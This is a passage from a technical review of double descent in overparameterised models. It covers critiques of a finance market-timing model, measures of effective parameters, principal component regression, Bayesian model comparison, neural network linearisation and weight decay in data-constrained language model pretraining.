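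With decades of data, the model could find earlier periods that resemble the present and average the returns that followed them. In a 12-month window, however, variables such as the dividend–price ratio change so slowly that the most similar months are usually the latest ones. The forecast then becomes an average of recent returns with the most weight on the latest, so trading on it is a "momentum" strategy, which bets that recent gains will continue. When the 15 variables fluctuate more, the distances between months grow and the weights shrink, so the investor takes smaller positions. The model produces this pattern of trading whether or not it has been profitable in the training data.

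Kelly and colleagues also standardise each feature within the window, so the inner-product formula no longer applies exactly. Nagel found that a simple adjustment gives forecasts that have a correlation of 0.93 with the model's own.

Nagel then built a momentum strategy with no fitted coefficients. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, and divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the 15 variables. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model. The model's ratio was slightly below the published figure because Nagel left out a rescaling of returns that can itself create some predictability. After Nagel controlled for the simple strategy as well as the market, the model's unexplained return fell by about two thirds, and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9.

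Two experiments with altered data test the explanation more directly. In the first, Nagel added an artificial component to the returns that made gains tend to reverse. The model still followed a momentum strategy, and its information ratio fell to −0.19. In the second, Nagel rebuilt the 15 variables after randomly flipping the signs of their monthly surprises. This removes much of their information about future returns but keeps their persistence and volatility. The information ratio was 0.23, almost the same as with the real variables.

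Nagel also argues that 12 months are too few for the model to learn much. With isotropic features, the minimum-norm fit captures a share n/p of the signal, which is 0.1% here. Nagel calculated the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, for a case matching the theoretical examples of Kelly and colleagues. The annual value was 0.017, or about 0.10 even with noiseless returns, both far below the reported performance. This calculation is weaker evidence than the results from the altered data, because a signal concentrated in a few high-variance directions would be easier to learn. Nagel argues, however, that persistent variables make learning harder because they cover less of the feature space in a given time.

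### The reply and a simpler benchmark

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud respond that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original work. They object that Nagel's strategy is not a fair benchmark, because Nagel designed it after seeing how the model behaved. This objection would matter if the goal were to compare investment strategies, but it matters less for judging whether the simple rule describes the model's behaviour.

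Kelly and Malamud also replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that were equally persistent but had constant volatility, and the model lost its advantage. Nagel answers that constant volatility removes the timing of the bets, so the model would also fail if the mechanical explanation were correct. Both sides' experiments suggest that the model depends on the changing volatility of its inputs. They do not rule out that this volatility contains real information about future returns, since Nagel's sign flips would leave that information intact.

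Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, used a simpler benchmark, the average return over the training window. They added an intercept to the model and varied the number of features from 2 to 12,000, with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. The minimum-norm fit showed double descent for every window length, with test error peaking near p = n and then falling. But a penalty of 10⁹, which reduces the forecast to the training average, gave a lower error at every model size.

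The isotropic formulas predict this pattern when the features contain no signal, because only the variance term remains and the best penalty is infinite. A second descent on real data is therefore not evidence that the larger model has learned anything.

The next table gives results for 1931 to 2020 with a 12-month window. The last two columns give t-statistics for the return left unexplained by the market alone and by the market and the 12-month average together.

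| Forecast | Sharpe ratio | Beyond the market | Beyond the market and the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 features, λ near 0 | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, λ from cross-validation | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

Holding the market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51. Cross-validation chose the largest available penalty, 10⁹, in 48% of months. When Guo and colleagues replaced the features with blocks from randomly chosen periods, the results hardly changed. The correct features gave a higher Sharpe ratio than the replacements in only a third of 100 trials.

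The original model has no intercept. Kelly and Malamud defend this on the grounds that the average monthly return is only 0.007. Guo and colleagues reply that the model uses returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16. Without an intercept, features with nonzero averages can take its place and reproduce the average return. When Guo and colleagues centred the features without adding an intercept, the Sharpe ratio of the minimum-norm fit fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

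These results make a large predictive signal in 12-month windows unlikely, but monthly returns are too noisy to exclude a small one. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on true predictability to measure what such models miss, and applies it to ridge fits with up to 20,000 random features. With 120-month windows and a light penalty, Guo and colleagues found a return beyond the average that was significant at the 5% level over the full period, but not when they chose the penalty by cross-validation.

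The criticism of the 12-month market-timing model does not apply to every large model in finance. Nagel cites a related model of individual stocks that earned higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12, as one would expect if it learns from past returns. The market-timing model, by contrast, does better with 12 months than with longer windows.

The choice among exact fits can also matter. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares the minimum-norm fit in an asset-pricing model with the exact fit that minimizes the sum of absolute coefficients, which sets many coefficients to zero. As the number of features grew past the threshold, the minimum-norm fit's average return levelled off, while the sparse fit's generally improved. The sparse fit had the higher Sharpe ratio only at model sizes well beyond the threshold.

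## Whether the number of features is the right measure of model size

The market-timing models had up to 12,000 features, but each forecast was only a weighted sum of 12 past returns. The number of features can therefore be a poor guide to how flexibly a model uses its data. Several researchers accept the double-descent curves but object to plotting them against the number of features.

### Two kinds of growth in one curve

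In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reproduced the tree, boosting and linear regression experiments of Belkin and colleagues, mainly on 10,000 MNIST images. They argue that in each experiment the models grow in one way up to the peak and in a different way after it. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree and then averaged many trees.

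Gradient boosting adds up small trees, each trained on the errors that the previous ones left. Belkin and colleagues added trees until the training error was about zero, then averaged more and more separately boosted models. Curth and colleagues varied the number of boosting rounds and the number of averaged models separately. The test error followed a U shape or fell and levelled off as the number of rounds grew, but only fell as the number of models grew. The second descent began wherever they switched from adding rounds to adding models.

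Adding features to a linear regression has a different effect once the number of features p exceeds the number of training examples n. Curth and colleagues prove that past p = n the minimum-norm fit is identical to a two-step procedure. The first step ignores the labels and finds the n principal directions in which the training inputs vary. The second runs ordinary least squares with the inputs' positions along those directions as its n features.

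The earlier example with training inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) has two such directions, along (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). The training inputs have positions (1.22, 0.71) and (1.22, −0.71) along them. Both labels are 3, so least squares gives the coefficients 2.45 and 0. The new input (1, 1, 0) has positions (0.82, 0), so the prediction is 2, the same as the minimum-norm fit gives.

Past the threshold, the second step always estimates n coefficients, and adding features only changes the directions. Curth and colleagues found that the smallest singular values of their feature table rose substantially as the number of features grew from 10,000 to 60,000. This matches the isotropic theory, in which directions with small singular values disappear as γ grows.

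To separate the two kinds of growth, they kept only the k directions of greatest variance and varied k independently of the number of excess features, p − k. Test error was U-shaped in k when the number of excess features was fixed, and it fell as that number grew when k was fixed. They could move or remove the peak by stopping k at 7,500, 5,000 or 2,500 and then adding only excess features. Alternating between the two kinds of growth produced several peaks, some of them beyond 10,000 features. A second descent could also occur in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

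According to these results, the second descent in trees and boosting occurs because the experimenters decided to start averaging. In linear regression, the minimum-norm rule itself causes the change. An analyst who keeps adding columns switches from one kind of growth to the other at p = n without choosing to, so the two-axis account explains the curve without implying that it is an artefact.

Another objection is that many analyses of linear regression change the prediction problem as p grows, as happens in the tables with a fixed total signal. Bach avoids this by keeping the problem fixed and regressing on a growing number of random combinations of the original features. He proves that double descent still occurs and illustrates this with an example of 200 observations in 400 dimensions.

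### Effective parameters in a small case

Statisticians often measure a model's size by its effective number of parameters instead of its number of coefficients. The classical count, also called degrees of freedom, adds up how strongly each label influences its own fitted value. It equals p for ordinary least squares and the sum of the shrinkage factors s/(s + λ) for ridge regression. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that it equals n for any exact fit, so it can't be used to distinguish exact fits that predict well from those that predict poorly.

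Curth and colleagues use a count that depends on the inputs where the model makes predictions. If w is the vector of a prediction's weights on the training labels, their count is n times the average of ‖w‖² over a chosen set of inputs. Noise gives each prediction a variance of σ²‖w‖², so the count is also n/σ² times the average variance of the predictions. For ridge regression and isotropic new inputs of variance 1, the count is the sum of s/(s + λ)² over the directions with data.

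The two-example case has sample variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which give the following counts.

| Count | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3 | 3 |
| Classical effective parameters | 2 | 1.25 |
| Curth and colleagues, training inputs | 2 | 0.81 |
| Curth and colleagues, isotropic test inputs | 2.67 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, the direction with sample variance 0.5 accounts for 2 of the 2.67 effective parameters on test inputs. The effective parameter count also varies between individual inputs. At (1, 1, 0), the weights are 1/3 and 1/3, and the count is 0.44. At (1, −1, 0), which lies along the lower-variance direction, the weights are 1 and −1, and the count is 4. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the two counts to 0.25 and 1.

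### The curve on a new axis

The next table gives the counts for minimum-norm fits with 100 examples, isotropic features, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, calculated with the large-sample formulas. The fourth column is a measure from Patil and colleagues.

| Features p | Classical count | Count on test inputs | Equivalent least-squares features | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 90 | 9 |
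| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 91 | 10.36 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 59 | 3 |
| 400 | 100 | 33 | 46 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 41 | 3.71 |

The classical count stays at 100 past the threshold, while the count on test inputs falls. The ridge penalty also lowers the count on test inputs. At p = 100, that count is infinite without a penalty, and the best penalty, 0.25, reduces it to 59.

Let P be the count on test inputs divided by n. Substituting it into the formula for the minimum-norm fit past the threshold gives

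test risk = r²/(1 + P) + σ²P

which is U-shaped in P when the SNR is above 1. In the table's example it is lowest at P = 1, where p = 200. As p grows, P falls, so the second descent runs down the right-hand side of the U, and the later climb towards the null risk runs up the left-hand side. Curth and colleagues found the same folding in their experiments. When they plotted test error against the count on test inputs, the double-descent shape disappeared for trees, boosting and linear regression.

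This U shape results partly from the choice of the new axis. P is the variance divided by σ², so the plot shows squared bias plus variance against variance. The U shape also depends on the squared bias falling at a slowing rate as the variance rises. The models do not all lie on one curve, either. The fits with 50 and 200 features both have 100 effective parameters, but their test risks are 1 and 3, respectively, because only the larger one has bias. The plots by Curth and colleagues likewise contain a separate curve for each number of excess features.

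The measure from Patil and colleagues starts from optimism, the gap between the error on new examples and the training error. They ask how many features an ordinary least-squares regression would need to have the same gap, assuming a correct linear model and Gaussian features. With d features, that gap is

σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

The table shows the version of the count in which Patil and colleagues replace the labels with pure noise, so it measures only how readily the method overfits. They prove that, for large n and p and features with general covariances, this count rises until p = n and then falls.

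This measure levels off at about 38 in the example, however many features the analyst adds. With very many features, the model's predictions for new inputs are close to zero, but it still fits every noisy training label, so the gap between test and training error never falls below σ². Curth and colleagues' count goes to zero as features are added because it ignores the training error.

A second version uses the real labels, so it includes bias. In the example, it gives 76, 78 and 80 for models with 200, 400 and 1,000 features. An exact fit has zero training error, so this version then depends only on the test error and the noise variance. It puts every model on a common scale, but it can't explain why one exact fit predicts better than another.

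### Peaks away from p = n

If the number of features, p, is a poor measure of model size, the peak should not always occur where p equals the number of examples, n. Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, prove that the peak lies below p = n in two cases.

In the first case, some of the examples are isotropic and the rest lie along one line. Suppose 60 of 100 examples are isotropic. The other 40 provide information about only one direction, so the fit has to estimate the remaining directions from the 60 isotropic examples. The risk peaks near p = 60 and falls again beyond it. At the peak the model still can't fit all the training labels, because no single slope along the line fits all 40 noisy labels there.

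In the second case, the peak depends on the ridge penalty. One strong direction carries the whole signal, and every feature also contains noise. Li and Sonthalia write the penalty as μ² without the 1/n, so λ is μ²/n. With the number of features fixed and the number of examples varying, they prove that the risk peaks at

p/n = 1/(1 + μ²)

With μ = 1 and 1,000 features, the peak is at 2,000 examples, where λ is 0.0005. This penalty is substantial because the noise in each feature has a variance of only 1/1,000. If the features were rescaled to give that noise a variance of 1, the equivalent penalty would be 0.5.

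The effect is much weaker when the number of features varies instead. With 1,000 examples and μ equal to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, the risk peaked only under the weakest penalty, μ = 0.1, for which 1/(1 + μ²) is 0.99. With stronger penalties, the norm of the coefficients could still peak even though the risk did not. Li and Sonthalia acknowledge that peaks below p = n seem limited to special cases.

Huang and colleagues explain many such shifts by the pattern of zeros in the data. If only half the features vary, the peak moves to p = 2n. If groups of examples share some of the features that vary, there can be peaks on both sides of p = n and none at p = n. This can happen, for instance, with two groups of 50 examples where two thirds of the features vary only in the first group, the remaining third vary in the second, and a fifth of that third also vary in the first.

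Under Huang and colleagues' rule, the first peak is at p = 75, where 50 features vary only in the first group and there are 50 examples to estimate them. Beyond that point, the first group has too few examples to determine even the features that vary only in that group, so its examples don't help estimate the shared ones. The second group's examples alone must then determine all of that group's features. The threshold for this is at p = 150, where the second group has 50 features, and there is no peak at p = 100.

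Huang and colleagues found something similar when they pooled real gene-expression data with artificial samples from a generative network. The test error had two peaks. They point out that synthetic samples can vary in far fewer directions than real ones. They conjecture that when every example varies in every direction, the only peak is at p = n, even if the examples have different principal directions. Their simulations are consistent with this.

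The peak can also be absent. Moakher and colleagues studied echo state networks, which turn a sequence into features by passing it through a fixed random network and train only the final linear layer. When the network is linear, the influence of old inputs decays exponentially, so however many features there are, they vary noticeably in only a few directions. The test error showed no peak as the number of features p passed the number of examples n, whereas with ordinary random projections it peaked near p = n.

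### Principal component regression

In principal component regression, the analyst keeps only the k directions in which the training inputs vary most and uses them to fit the labels by least squares. If k is well below n, the fit has few coefficients to estimate even when p exceeds n.

In the earlier example with ten strong features, 90 weak ones and 100 examples, the minimum-norm fit has infinite expected risk. The ten directions in which the sample varies most almost coincide with the strong features, so regression on those directions has a risk of about 0.11.

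Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, analyse data of this general kind, with a few strong directions and many weak ones. They find that principal component regression prevents the peak at the interpolation threshold and confirm this in simulations. *PCA, Double Descent, and Gaussian Processes*, a talk abstract from the Fields Institute, also reports that the method avoids the divergence for some data models. The talk's risk bounds depend on how closely the sample's principal directions match the true ones.

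The peak returns if k, the number of components, grows to n, the number of examples. In *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, Xu and Hsu (2019) keep the statistical problem fixed and vary k from below n to above it. According to Li and Sonthalia, the risk still peaks where k equals n. With noisy labels, which side of the peak has the lower risk depends on an exponent in the data model. These findings agree with those of Gedon and colleagues if the relevant size is the number of directions in the regression rather than the number of columns in the original table.

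Discarding narrow directions loses any signal they contain. Curth and colleagues cite the statistician John Tukey's view that wide directions are likely to matter more for prediction unless nature is "downright mean".

### Occam's razor and the marginal likelihood

A Bayesian can compare models by their marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed labels after averaging over the prior on the coefficients. Polson and Sokolov argue that this comparison favours simpler models and that double descent does not conflict with it. Their example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. If an arithmetic progression's start and step are whole numbers from −50 to 50, with every pair equally likely, the probability of this sequence is 1/101², or about 0.0001. A cubic curve can also fit the four numbers, but its prior covers many more sequences, so it may give this one a lower probability.

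The two ideas are compatible because they concern different quantities. The marginal likelihood measures how well the whole prior predicted the observed labels, while test risk measures how well one fitted model predicts new cases. Polson and Sokolov recognise this difference. They note that the usual double-descent plot shows the risk for one model at a time, whereas a full Bayesian analysis would average over models, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

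But they also write that the marginal likelihood "will always favor lower-dimensional models", which is too strong. In the earlier case of a single example with label 1 and p equal features, the label has prior variance σ² + pτ². With σ² = τ² = 1, the marginal likelihood is 0.22 for one feature, 0.12 for nine and 0.04 for 99. Setting τ² to 1/p instead keeps the prior over functions the same, and the marginal likelihood is then 0.22 for every p. In this case, the marginal likelihood therefore penalises a wider prior over functions, not a larger number of coefficients.

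A larger example, from Belkin and colleagues, shows how far the marginal likelihood and the test risk can diverge. It has 40 examples and 100 relevant features, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. For minimum-norm fits, the average test risk is 6.5 with 45 randomly chosen features and 0.63 with all 100. The next table compares the two models' average log marginal likelihoods, calculated from large-sample formulas. It also includes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common approximation that penalizes each coefficient by ½ log n.

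| Comparison | Favoured model | Difference in log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance matches the true coefficients | 100 features | 2.7 |
| Extremely wide prior on every coefficient | 45 features | 26 |
| BIC | 45 features | 101 |

With the matched prior, the larger model is favoured by a factor of about 15. When the coefficients come from the prior, relevant features cannot make the labels harder to predict on average, so the razor does not penalise them. Under the extremely wide prior, which leads to the minimum-norm fit, the marginal likelihood favours the model near the peak by a factor of more than 100 billion, although its test risk is ten times as high. Polson and Sokolov warn that BIC is a poor approximation when p exceeds n, and the last row supports this warning.

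Their formal definition of Bayesian double descent has a different problem: linear regression with the same independent Gaussian prior on every coefficient cannot satisfy it. The definition requires the average squared error of the posterior mean, when the true coefficients are drawn from the model's own prior, to fall again once the number of coefficients passes n. In this model, each new coefficient adds its own uncertainty and never makes the others easier to estimate, so the total error rises. A peak appears only when the penalty is much weaker than is appropriate for the true signal and noise, as it is for the minimum-norm fit near p = n.

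### What is left of the challenge to bias and variance

Double descent shows that variance does not have to keep rising with the number of coefficients, so Belkin and colleagues were right that the textbook U-shaped curve, drawn against that number, is incomplete. Double descent does not contradict the bias-variance decomposition, which is an identity. Selection rules that add a fixed penalty per coefficient can perform very badly, as BIC does in the last example.

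Curth and colleagues are right that explaining the second descent requires no new statistical principle. Past the threshold, the fit estimates a fixed number of coefficients along directions that become less sensitive to noise as the number of features grows. Curth and colleagues' count of effective parameters describes this change better than the number of features does, and an analyst can calculate it for a ridge or minimum-norm fit without test labels.

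They also suggest that this count could help choose between models that all have zero training error, and give what they call anecdotal evidence from boosting. In the isotropic example, this rule would choose the model with 1,000 features (11 effective parameters, risk 3.71) over the model with 200 features (100 effective parameters, risk 3). The count leaves out bias, which makes up almost all of the larger model's error. Leave-one-out error includes both bias and variance, and it also works for models that fit the training data exactly.

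## Whether the linear account carries over to neural networks

Every model discussed so far has been a weighted sum of fixed features. A neural network computes its own features in its inner layers, and training changes them. To apply the linear formulas to a network, theorists first approximate it by a linear model and then replace that model's features with Gaussian ones. Either step can fail, and the linear approximation fails when the network learns features suited to its task.

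### Linearising around the starting weights

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on the input x, and w₀ for the weights before training. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀)·∇f(x; w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) measures how strongly each weight affects the output at the start of training. It depends on x but not on what the network learns, so it acts as a fixed set of features, one per weight. The coefficients are the changes w − w₀. Gradient descent starts with these changes at zero, so in this approximation it finds the exact fit that moves the weights least. A ridge penalty on the changes would correspond to a prior centred on w₀, whereas weight decay, the usual penalty for networks, pulls the weights towards zero.

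A small example shows why width helps. Suppose a network with N hidden units computes

(1/√N)(a₁v₁ + … + a_Nv_N)x

Every weight starts at 1 or −1, and half of the products are 1 and half are −1, so the output starts at zero. The network can learn the function x by moving every weight by 1/(2√N), which is 0.25 for 4 units and 0.005 for 10,000. The gradient features are the weights multiplied by x/√N, so they change by 25% in the narrow network and by 0.5% in the wide one.

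Theorists call this regime lazy training. A theorem in *Overparametrized models* (Montanari, 2025) bounds the gap between a trained network with one hidden layer and its linear approximation. The bound shrinks as the network's width or output scale increases. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires about 100 million weights for 10,000 examples at an output scale of 1, though Montanari thinks the number of weights probably only needs to be proportional to the number of examples.

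### Replacing the features with Gaussian ones

The features of a linearised network are nonlinear functions of the same input, so they are not independent Gaussian variables. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that, in large samples, replacing them with Gaussian features that have the same means and covariances leaves the errors unchanged.

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved a case that needs only this second step. Their network has one hidden layer with random weights that never change, and training fits only the output coefficients. This is exactly a linear regression, but on nonlinear features. Suppose each feature is max(0, w·x), where x has d inputs of variance 1 and w is a random vector of length 1. In the equivalent Gaussian model the feature becomes

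0.40 + 0.50(w·x) + 0.30g

where g is a fresh standard Gaussian variable for every feature and example. The first two terms are the best straight-line approximation to the feature, and 0.30 is the standard deviation of what the line misses. That remainder is an exact function of the input, yet it affects the test risk like independent noise. Random features therefore behave like the earlier buoys, as many noisy readings of a few hidden variables, which here are the raw inputs.

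The values in the table come from Mei and Montanari's formula for the limit of a vanishing penalty, with 300 examples and 100 raw inputs. The target is linear, with r² = 4 and σ² = 1.

| Random features p | Squared bias | Variance | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.53 | 0.11 | 3.64 |
| 75 | 2.93 | 0.33 | 3.26 |
| 150 | 2.48 | 1.00 | 3.48 |
| 300 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 600 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
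| 1,200 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Far more | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

With isotropic features, the bias kept rising as the model widened past the threshold. Here both bias and variance fall as the errors in the readings average out, so the widest model is the best. The bias also peaks near p = n, because a limited number of noisy readings cannot reproduce the target exactly and the fit amplifies the leftover error just as it amplifies label noise. Mei and Montanari's simulations show this peak even when the labels have no noise.

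In the limit of many features, the formula reduces to ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of d/(2.75n), which is 0.121 in this example. Here 2.75 is the ratio of the squared slope to the variance of the remainder. The best penalty for such a regression is 0.083, so the features already shrink the fit slightly too much, and adding a positive λ makes the fit worse. Mei and Montanari call this shrinkage "self-induced" regularisation. They prove that for very wide models a vanishing λ is best above a critical SNR, which is 2.75 for these features by their formula, and that a positive λ helps below it. (The two cases are swapped in two of their displayed equations.) With the best λ at each size, their plotted curves have no peak and fall steadily as features are added.

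They multiply the penalty by p/d, so in the convention used here λ grows with the number of features. This stops the penalty from losing its effect as the model widens, which would happen with a fixed λ.

The model is also severely limited, because when n and p are proportional to d, random features learn only the linear part of the target and the rest acts as noise. Mei and Montanari simulated this with 300 examples and 100 inputs, using one linear target with noise of variance 0.5 and two noiseless targets that included a quadratic term of variance 0.5. All three gave nearly the same test error.

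Gaussian equivalence can fail in other settings. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies random features when n and p grow like d², which is enough data to learn quadratic functions. It compares two targets for which the Gaussian model predicts identical errors. One depends on a single direction of the input, and the other is a random polynomial in all the inputs. The prediction was right for both targets when training and testing used squared error, but wrong for the single-direction target when either step used another loss.

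The fitted function then contains a non-Gaussian component along that direction. Squared error is unaffected because it depends only on means and covariances, but other losses depend on the whole distribution. Wen and colleagues recover the correct answer by adding a few non-Gaussian features to the Gaussian model. This is reassuring for the squared-error formulas in the earlier sections, but less so for language models, which train on a logarithmic loss.

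### When the features move

The linearised network fails on some targets that a single neuron can learn. Montanari's example is a label equal to σ(w*·x) plus noise, where w* is an unknown direction and σ is a smooth increasing function. Gradient descent on a single neuron of the same form finds w*, and the excess error falls roughly as d/n. A very wide network in the lazy regime reaches zero training error, but with between d and d² examples it learns only the linear part of σ. If σ is a steep S-shaped curve, the part it misses can approach 36% of the target's variance.

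So the larger network can do worse here, even though it could represent the target exactly. Its features start spread over all directions and hardly move, whereas the single neuron turns towards the one direction the target depends on. With 100 inputs, a lazy network needs about 10,000 examples to learn the quadratic part of a function and about a million to learn the cubic part.

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the weakness of random features to a representation that is not adapted to the target, and proves that full training can do significantly better. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, also end with the failure of lazy training on "ridge functions". These are functions that vary along only one direction of the input, and they are unrelated to the ridge penalty.

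The linear account can still describe a trained network's last layer if the learned features are taken as given. Wen and colleagues note that Gaussian models have predicted errors well in numerical studies on the features of trained networks. But because such a calculation starts from the finished features, it cannot predict how they would change if the network were wider or trained for longer.

### "Deep Double Descent"

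In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the peak directly in modern networks. The number of weights is a poor guide to what a network can fit, so they defined effective model complexity. Shah summarises this in the Alignment Newsletter as the size of the largest training set on which a given training procedure reaches an error of at most some small value, which they set at 0.1. They expected the peak where effective model complexity is close to the actual number of training examples.

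The definition gives roughly the same threshold as the linear account. Least squares with 100 features and σ² = 1 has an average training error of 1 − 100/n, which reaches 0.1 at about 111 examples. Unlike a count of coefficients, effective model complexity also depends on the length of training, the regularisation and the noise in the labels.

The experiments covered image classification and translation, using convolutional networks, residual networks (ResNets, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it) and transformers, the architecture behind language models. Test error could peak as the networks became wider. For a fixed large network, it could also fall, rise and fall again as training continued. More data could also increase the test loss. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a case in which this happened with four and a half times as much data,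 because the extra examples moved the threshold up to the size of the model.

In most of these results, the peak was quite small or absent unless 10–20% of the labels were wrong. This fits the linear theory, in which label noise raises the peak but the peak can occur without it.

The peak over training time was harder to explain. Shah objected that if gradient descent tends toward simple solutions, it does so throughout training, so it is unclear why this tendency would take effect only after the network has fitted the noise. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes an alternative explanation from earlier work, in which parts of a network learn at different speeds and each has its own bias-variance trade-off. Training for longer acts much like lowering λ, so a linear model with two unequal features can also produce this peak without any threshold.

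*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) found no peak in test error for networks trained on 10,000 clean MNIST images. Training accuracy reached 100% at a width of 32. Test accuracy rose without a dip, from 89.7% at width 8 to 95.4% at 32, 96.7% at 128 and 96.8% at 1,024. If the threshold is defined as the point where the number of weights equals the number of output values (100,000), it lies between widths 64 and 128, where test accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7%. The widths doubled at each step, so a narrow peak could have fallen between them.

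*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) also trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, without explicit regularisation. Ten or fewer hidden units were enough to fit every training set exactly, and test error only fell as more were added. The paper describes this as a partial manifestation of double descent, but a falling curve with no peak before it is equally consistent with larger networks being better.

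No theoretical result for networks that learn their features is comparable to the exact results for linear regression. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) derives a bound intended for deep networks, which separates possible sources of error but does not give a tight formula for the risk.

### Weight decay when data are scarce

Language models offer a newer test. Developers have usually trained them on each token (a word or part of a word) only once, with a weight decay of about 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train them when computing power is plentiful but text is not. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters for several passes over the same 200 million tokens.

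With the usual weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When they tuned weight decay as well, the loss fell steadily as the models got larger. The next table lists the best settings. Its last column is weight decay times the peak learning rate, which is the fraction by which their optimiser, AdamW, shrinks the weights at each step at that rate.

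| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best weight decay | Learning rate | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.32% |

Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory of overparameterised regression, in which the error falls steadily with size if the penalty is tuned. The parallel is close in one respect, because the loss no longer fell steadily when they used the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 at every size, just as a single fixed penalty in regression can leave a peak that tuning would remove.

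They also fitted a curve in which the loss approaches a limit of 3.43 at a rate of about 1/p, where p is the number of parameters. In the random-features table, the distance from the wide limit shrinks in proportion to 1/(p − n), which is close to 1/p when p is much larger than n. However, they fitted three free constants to only four models, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens, and strong weight decay lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They also found that having less data harms larger models more, even when each model's regularisation is well tuned. Hiding random parts of the input during training lowered the loss further, by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the largest ones.

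*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) measures how the best settings change with data, model size and number of passes. They searched 110 combinations of these and fitted a power law to the results. The table compares the fitted exponents with those of λ* = σ²γ/r², the best ridge penalty for isotropic features. An exponent of −1 means the setting halves when the quantity it depends on doubles.

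| Setting | Unique tokens | Parameters | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ* with a fixed total signal | −1 | 1 | – |
| Best weight decay | −0.87 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Best weight decay × learning rate | −1.01 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The dependence on data is close to the linear prediction, while the dependence on model size has the right sign but is much weaker than predicted. The rise with the number of passes also makes sense, since longer training loses the regularising effect of early stopping.

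If the best weight decay depended only on the ratio of parameters to tokens, as λ* does, it would stay the same when both doubled. Kim and colleagues found that it stayed roughly the same, at about 0.8 for a fixed ratio. Under Baron and colleagues' power law, it falls by 28% with each doubling. The two groups used different optimisers, which may explain the disagreement.

It is unclear how much evidence these exponents provide about the linear theory. The best penalty, λ*, rises in proportion to p only when the total signal is fixed and spread evenly over the features. In other examples it fell as p grew, or was zero. Because the theory allows all of these outcomes, a rising weight decay is little evidence for it. Weight decay is also not a direct counterpart of λ, because AdamW rescales the gradients. In the table from Kim and colleagues, weight decay never falls as the models grow, but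 the shrinkage per step rises and then falls.

The untuned models' loss fell and then rose as model size increased, which fits both the first half of a double descent curve and an ordinary U-shaped curve. Four sizes are too few to show whether the loss would have fallen again, so the result is not evidence of double descent. Kim and colleagues add that their largest model had fewer layers than the next largest, which may have contributed to its poor result.

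One of their findings does conflict with the linear account. They trained several models of the same size on the same tokens and averaged the models' outputs. With 300 million parameters per model, the estimated limit of the loss as more models were added was 3.34, below the 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. Halving each model's weight decay and doubling its passes over the tokens lowered the limit to 3.27.

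The lighter weight decay has a parallel in linear regression, because averaging removes noise that each member would otherwise have to suppress. The gain over a single large model has no such parallel, because ridge regression has only one solution for each λ. Retraining on the examples in a different order and averaging the results would change nothing. In the language models, averaging members that differed only in the order of their data gave most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks learn different useful features, which the linear approximation leaves out.

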